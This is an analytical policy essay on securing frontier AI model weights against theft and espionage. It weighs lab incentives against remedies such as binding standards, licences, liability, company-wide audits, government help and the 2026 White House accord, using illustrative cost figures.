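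It takes years to get ready, because money can't speed up every part of the work. Buildings are the clearest example, since a company can add guards and cameras to a finished one fairly easily, but moving it away from a road, or shielding every room so that no signals escape, may mean starting again. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes a warning from Edouard Harris, who co-wrote a 2025 report on data centre security, that America could end up with dozens of sites that nobody can convert to the necessary standard. He and his co-author believed that even the most advanced sites under construction, including OpenAI's Stargate project, were probably vulnerable to theft and to cheap sabotage that could disable them for months.

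Deciding early whether to build for SL5 can save money. Suppose, using invented figures, that a data centre costs $10 billion and designing it for SL5 from the start would add $1 billion. If the company builds it the ordinary way and later needs SL5, it must spend another $11 billion on a new site. The extra $1 billion is therefore worth spending if there is more than about a 9 percent chance that the company will need SL5 during the life of the building. Counting the years lost while building the replacement would lower that threshold.

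Hardware has a similar problem. *AI Security Priorities* called for chips that keep weights sealed off while processing them, and a tamper-resistant module to hold the weights. Engineers have to design and test such parts, and a lab can't add them to chips it already owns. Thiergart thought there was no time to move the whole supply chain to the United States, so labs would need other protections to make up for parts they can't fully trust.

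Staffing may be the hardest part of government security to copy. Thiergart considered government clearances too slow for an industry with so many foreign staff, so someone would have to invent a faster way to vet thousands of people. She also thought that the strict secrecy between teams in government programmes would reduce labs' productivity too much, and that few leading engineers would agree to live beside a data centre in the desert.

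Thiergart also asked whether a model at SL5 could serve customers at all. SL5 may require a lab to cut its systems off from every outside network, in which case the model would earn nothing from subscriptions. A lab might then keep its best model at SL5 for its own research and sell access to a weaker one from less protected sites. That would work only while the weaker model was competitive. Its weights would also be easier to steal, which might be acceptable if a thief could do little harm with them.

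Jason Ross Arnold (2025) contrasted the years it takes to build secure data centres and supply chains with the months between advances in AI in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*. If a secure site takes three years to plan and build, and a lab trains a new leading model every six months, a site it starts planning today won't be ready until the sixth model from now. The lab has to choose the site's defences before it knows what that model can do. If it waits to start planning until a model is clearly dangerous enough to need SL5, it will have to run that model and the next five somewhere less secure, or not run them at all.

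Labs can do some of the work faster. Anthropic has already built restricted clusters for its most sensitive models, and a lab can simplify its software without waiting for a new building. Thiergart considered this simplification essential because every extra component gives an attacker another way in. AI may also speed up the programming, but it is much less likely to shorten the time needed to get a building permit, pour concrete or learn whether a new employee can be trusted.

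### What about the other developers?

The Financial Times' ratings cover only OpenAI and Anthropic, and no comparable ratings are public for Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers. Thiergart's remark that some frontier labs were far behind the rest might apply to one of these companies, but she didn't say which labs she meant. In 2024, the consultancy Gladstone AI met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs, and told The Washington Times (2024) that some of their assessments of security issues were "totally untethered to reality". It refused to say which labs had which problems, in order to protect its sources.

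Public indices compare more companies but don't test their defences. Stelling and colleagues scored companies' promises, and the Future of Life Institute's index grades companies on safety in general. A lab could improve its scores by writing a better policy without making its weights harder to steal.

The other evidence is indirect. In the Ding case, Google's large security teams did not stop an insider. xAI would be somewhere around SL3 if it met its stated goal, and Meta's promise has a commercial exception. This isn't enough to rank Google, xAI and Meta against OpenAI and Anthropic.

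Thiergart noted that China had so far published the weights of most of its models, so nobody needs to steal those. Chinese developers still have unreleased models and training methods that American intelligence services have obvious reasons to want. Outsiders know almost nothing about how well the companies protect them.

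## What would make it pay for labs to put security first?

According to the December 2026 ratings, a capable intelligence agency could still steal Anthropic's and OpenAI's model weights, despite a year of heavy spending on security. Better defences would take more money and time. Whether the labs build them depends on how much of that money and time they expect to recover.

### What labs gain from security now

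The fear of losing trade secrets is probably the strongest incentive. A lab whose weights appeared for sale would lose customers, and one whose training methods reached a rival would lose part of its lead. Labs act on this fear without a law requiring it. Anthropic is replacing software from outside suppliers with its own code to make its weights harder to steal, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026). But this fear gives labs less reason to guard against spies, whose thefts may go unnoticed.

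Customers mainly care about their own data. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to problems with how its Fable model retains data. A bank that uses Claude has much less reason to worry about Claude's weights, because its service continues if someone copies them. The bank also can't tell from outside which lab guards its weights best.

Governments have reason to care who else has the models they use, so their contracts could be a stronger incentive for security. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend that governments make audits a condition of buying frontier AI, especially for defence and health. No lab has publicly described a contract that depends on reaching a particular security level for its weights.

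Good practices can also attract staff. Amodei writes that rivals became more interested in Anthropic's responsible practices once recruits had named them as reasons for joining. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz worries that some candidates praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of how much it matters. The evidence also concerns safety more than security. Fortune's *AI safety is helping companies attract AI talent* (2024), for example, discussed Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI to do much the same safety research at Anthropic. Researchers who admire a lab's safety work may still dislike security rules, such as having to ask permission to read a colleague's code.

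### How did investors react to Anthropic's delay?

Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9 percent on November 30, the day Amodei announced the delay to its next model. They rose about 7 percent at the opening, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Later in the day they were up 8 percent, at $99, according to a Financial Times figure repeated by HuffPost Greece (2026), and 8.37 percent according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (The National, 2026).

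Some investors may have liked the company's caution, but there were other reasons to buy. *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026) reports that technology shares generally rose that day, with Alphabet up 7.4 percent, and that bargain hunters were buying Anthropic after it had fallen below its original sale price. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), from a German investor site, also mentions speculation about strong revenue in November. It puts the shares' lowest price at $73.85 on November 25 and their close two days later at $91.88. Because the shares had already risen 24 percent shortly before the announcement, the 16 percent rise on the day shows very little about what investors think of security.

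Investors also have little direct influence on Anthropic. Public shareholders have no say in how the company is run, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), and Mowshowitz explains that the founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters. Because shareholders can't force the founders to hurry, the founders can pay for security more easily, but shareholders also can't force them to be careful.

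### Does any lab tie pay to security?

Microsoft bases part of its executives' bonuses on security, but no frontier lab is publicly known to do the same or to make promotion depend on security. Companies publish little about how they promote people, so a lab could have such a promotion rule without announcing it.

Anthropic's prospectus shows that Amodei received $17.96 million for 2025, mostly in shares and options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The article describes two conditions for receiving the shares, that time passes and that the share sale goes ahead, and mentions no security target. Anthropic can take pay back if it has to correct its accounts, but the article reports no similar rule for a theft of model weights.

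A security bonus would have to be large to matter. Between June 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic awarded Amodei about 4.6 million shares, not counting options. At the November 30 price, a 1 percent move in the share price changes their value by about $4.9 million, more than three times his annual salary of $1.38 million. He therefore has a strong financial reason to prevent a theft that would frighten investors, but a much weaker one to prevent a theft they would never hear about.

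The same problem affects the people who judge risk. The LessWrong post *Pay risk evaluators in cash not equity* proposes paying them in a way that doesn't depend on the company's value. A security engineer paid in cash loses no money when she delays a launch. One commenter objected that companies pay in shares because they lack cash, but Anthropic has plenty. A better objection is that an engineer without shares also loses less if a theft ruins the company.

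### Is self-interest enough?

The best argument against new rules is that labs already have a huge amount to lose. Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion at the end of November, and it delayed its next model and moved dozens of technical staff to work such as security and monitoring, though no law required it to. Its managers also know more about its systems than a regulator would.

Self-interest has led labs to invest a lot in security, and that may be enough against criminals. It has not led them to provide the SL4 protection that Anthropic recommends for the industry's most dangerous models. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. In the earlier example, a $200 million control cost the company $50 million more than it saved, because outsiders bear most of the harm from a theft. Losing $100 million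 in sales to a rival that skipped the control raised the shortfall to $150 million.

### Binding security standards

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more", The Free Press Journal reported. A law could specify which attackers a lab must be able to stop, set a deadline and punish labs that miss it.

A binding standard addresses both the harm to outsiders and the pressure from rivals. In the example, the rival would have to buy the control too, so the company would keep its $100 million in sales. An expected penalty of more than $50 million would then make the control worth buying.

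In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed in June 2026 that developers of advanced models be required to meet strong standards for protecting weights, hire people to regularly attack their defences, and work with the government against the most capable attackers. According to Deutscher, Amodei added in November that outside auditors should use simulated cyberattacks to test how well a lab protects its weights. A lab with weak security would find such a test harder to pass than a checklist. It can encrypt every copy of its weights, as a checklist requires, and still lose them through one engineer's badly protected account.

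The main objection is that lawmakers may choose the wrong standard. Karnofsky (2024) warned in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI* that premature rules could be badly designed and obstruct progress, but that moving too slowly could mean tolerating serious risks. For theft, lawmakers can now work from RAND's detailed lists. They would have a strong case for requiring SL3, which resembles what other regulated industries already do, but a much weaker one for requiring SL5, which no lab has shown to be achievable.

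In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for regulating large AI developers as companies rather than regulating particular models. This approach suits security well because a lab has networks, staff and secret training methods to protect before it finishes a model.

Critics suspect that the leading labs want rules that keep out competitors. Pankit Desai, who runs the security company Sequretek, argued that American labs are losing business to cheaper Chinese models and want to protect themselves with barriers "which they will define", according to Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller labs had a related complaint in August 2026, after the White House met the largest companies and kept its rules for frontier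 models private.

Anthropic's June proposal would spare most small companies. It covers developers that use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. But if adequate security cost $300 million a year, that would be 60 percent of revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold and less than half a percent for Anthropic, so the rule would still favor the biggest labs. Exempting more companies would reduce this advantage, but a thief could then target an exempt lab that has a dangerous model.

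### Licences and the power to block training

A government could also forbid a lab to train or release a model until its defences are good enough. This helps because a theft of weights can't be undone, and because a chief executive can overrule a security team but not a government. In June, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block releases, and by November he wanted it to be able to block training too, if a model crossed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. On the same day, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman wrote that passing each new threshold should require proof of sufficient safeguards, Deutscher reported.

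Desai objected that nobody can enforce such thresholds until there are reliable ways to measure capability, which Amodei admits are still in development. Capability tests may also come too late to prevent theft, because a regulator can run them only once the model's weights exist and can be stolen. A licence could instead depend on the lab's defences. For example, a lab might have to withstand a simulated attack on a computing cluster before using it for any very large training run.

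A government might also abuse the power to block a model to punish a company it dislikes. Amodei's June proposal therefore limited the power to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Theft isn't on the list. A stolen model could contribute to all four dangers, but a lab could argue that poor security alone isn't a reason to block its model.

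Amodei also wants labs to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. The National reported that this would give researchers time to test the model and improve security, but the weights would already exist, so spies would have the same time to steal them. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait.

### Would rules help China?

President Trump has argued for lighter AI rules, warning that strict ones could slow American development and let China catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The concern is reasonable, because American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Amodei, as reported by WPXI. A rule that delayed every American lab by six weeks would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead.

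A theft could wipe out the whole lead, though. If only the lead mattered, the six-week delay would have to cut the chance of such a theft by more than 13 percentage points to be worthwhile with a 12-month lead, or by more than 25 points with a six-month lead. Effective rules might achieve that. If the rules only added slow paperwork and left the weights just as exposed, Trump would be right.

Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with tighter controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, to give American labs more time to be careful. The National quotes him as also wanting "strong security to protect model weights and algorithmic secrets". Anthropic would gain commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

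### Liability

If people harmed by a stolen model could sue the lab for failing to take reasonable care, the lab would have to count some of their losses as its own. Liability also doesn't require a regulator to know which controls are best, because the lab can choose whatever prevents the most harm for the money. In Global Security Mag's *Pacing AI innovation*, Ted Miracco, who runs the security company Approov, called product liability the most effective safeguard.

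A small chance of having to compensate victims could be enough to make a lab invest in security. In the example, a theft costs outsiders $9 billion. Even with a careless rival, the control is worth buying if victims have more than about an 11 percent chance of winning full compensation.

Victims might not have even that chance. A hospital attacked by foreign hackers would have to show that the hackers used a stolen model, identify the lab it came from, and prove that the lab had been careless. If a spy service copied the model secretly, nobody would know whom to sue. The damage could also exceed what the lab can pay, although this matters less for a company worth over $1 trillion than for a small one. Liability is therefore most useful against thefts that become public, which are the ones labs already fear most.

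Amodei wants liability to remain alongside regulation, and doesn't want companies to escape it just by complying with the rules. Mowshowitz agrees, and thinks liability isn't enough on its own. Insurance could make liability more effective. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require labs that sell to them to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. An insurer that would have to pay for a theft has a good reason to inspect a lab's defences and charge a careless lab more.

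### Audits of whole companies

The main purpose of an audit is to make good security visible. Boards, customers and insurers can't reward a lab for defences they can't see, and the lab's own description isn't very reliable. Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors examine a company's models and its practices as a whole, including information security, computing hardware and decision-making. The auditors would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

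To do this, auditors would need confidential records, details of how the company trains models and divides its computing power, and interviews with staff. If a lab claims that nobody has permanent access to its weights, an auditor could get a list of every account that can open them and compare it with the access logs. To judge the culture, she could read the records of recent launches and ask security engineers what happened when they objected. If managers had granted 40 exceptions to security rules before launches and refused none, she would learn more from that than from the written policy.

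The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, which roughly matches the best current practice. The second level, the near-term goal for the leading labs, gives auditors more access and covers more of the company. The top two levels aren't feasible yet. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Auditors would continuously monitor things that can change in a day, such as access permissions, and review slower-changing things, such as culture, at intervals. A serious incident would trigger a new review.

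An auditor who depends on a lab for access or income may be reluctant to criticise it. Evaluators can currently test models only if companies let them, and one expert told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that "you have to stay on their good side". Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms that stop labs from shopping for a friendly auditor, waiting periods before people move between labs and auditors, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several contributors to their paper work for organisations that assess AI companies and could benefit from more audits, but they propose strict conditions for their own industry. Even a frank audit might change little if the lab can ignore it, and Mowshowitz doubts that mandatory audits would have any force.

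Strict secrecy makes auditing harder. If a lab copied the military and let only a few cleared people see its most important work, outsiders would have to trust those people about its safety as well as its security. This is a serious drawback, because a lab could use rules meant to stop spies to hide a dangerous model or a careless decision. Mowshowitz thinks labs' desire to protect their intellectual property has already weakened the promise of employee-like access for evaluators. Auditors could read the most sensitive files on the lab's premises under strict confidentiality agreements, then publish a summary and give the full report to the board. This protects the secrets better than sending files out, but the public still has to trust the auditor.

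### Help from the government

Intelligence agencies know some things about the people trying to steal from labs that the labs themselves don't. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official, wants the government to give labs classified threat assessments and specialist help, The Free Press Journal reported. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI similarly says that no company can replicate the government's classified intelligence, cybersecurity expertise and secure computing facilities.

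Warnings about real attacks would help executives who can't see what security is worth. If a government agency told a lab that a foreign intelligence service was trying to recruit engineers on a particular team, the lab's managers would find it much harder to put off protecting that team. Government specialists could also attack a lab's systems as a hostile state would and show the lab what to fix.

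Funding or shared facilities would reduce the effect of the externality. In the example without a careless rival, a government contribution of just over $50 million would persuade the company to buy a control that saves everyone else $1.35 billion. Shared facilities would help small labs most, since they can least afford their own.

Taxpayers may reasonably ask why they should pay for security at companies with billions in cash. A lab that expects government help may also delay its own spending until the help arrives. Governments usually restrict who can see secret intelligence, which is awkward for labs with many foreign staff. The government could charge large companies for its help and subsidise only defences against attacks by states, which go beyond what a private business normally has to provide.

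### An agreement among labs

Labs could also agree to adopt the same protections by the same date, so that none would lose customers to competitors by paying for security. According to Deutscher, Altman and Brockman wrote in November that OpenAI had also delayed its next flagship model. The two leading labs were therefore being cautious at the same time, with no known agreement to do so.

The closest thing to an agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed in late September 2026. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company promises internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them. The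 wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) applies the controls to dangerous capabilities, alignment, and models that hack other systems, but doesn't mention theft of weights.

A security team could still benefit if its company had the new auditor and board committee cover theft too. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they could add one for protecting weights. The accord doesn't yet name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could both keep their promises with very different levels of security.

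Voluntary agreements are also easy to abandon. InfoCom reported that Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that one company backing out of its commitments is enough to endanger the public. A lab could save money by secretly skipping an expensive control that its rivals paid for, so the others need a way to check that it is complying. Competition law may also limit what rivals can agree about delaying products.

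The table shows some of these remedies applied to the example, assuming that victims of a theft have a 10 percent chance of recovering the full $9 billion and that any government contribution is $100 million.

| What changes | Company's gain or loss from buying the control |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and the rival doesn't buy it | –$150 million |
| Both companies agree to buy it | –$50 million |
| Victims can sue | –$15 million |
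| The government contributes | –$50 million |
| Both companies agree, and victims can sue | +$85 million |
| Both companies agree, and the government contributes | +$50 million |

With these figures, an agreement isn't enough even if both companies keep it, because they still ignore the harm to outsiders. Neither of the other two remedies is enough alone, but either works when combined with the agreement. A binding standard can work alone if the penalty is large enough and officials can tell who has complied.

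The rules should also not punish labs that are already careful. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues make this a condition for any government action on automated AI research, and add that such action must not concentrate power in a few companies. A law that required every lab to improve its security by one level, for example, would cost a lab at SL3 far more than a careless one at SL1. Requiring all labs to reach the same level would put most of the cost on those that had done the least.

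Congress may soon have a chance to write such a law. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and their leaders have supported AI legislation, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, writes that the White House may resist. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports little enthusiasm for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. The accord leaves some room for compromise, since Trump and the companies agreed that turning its steps into law might eventually make sense.
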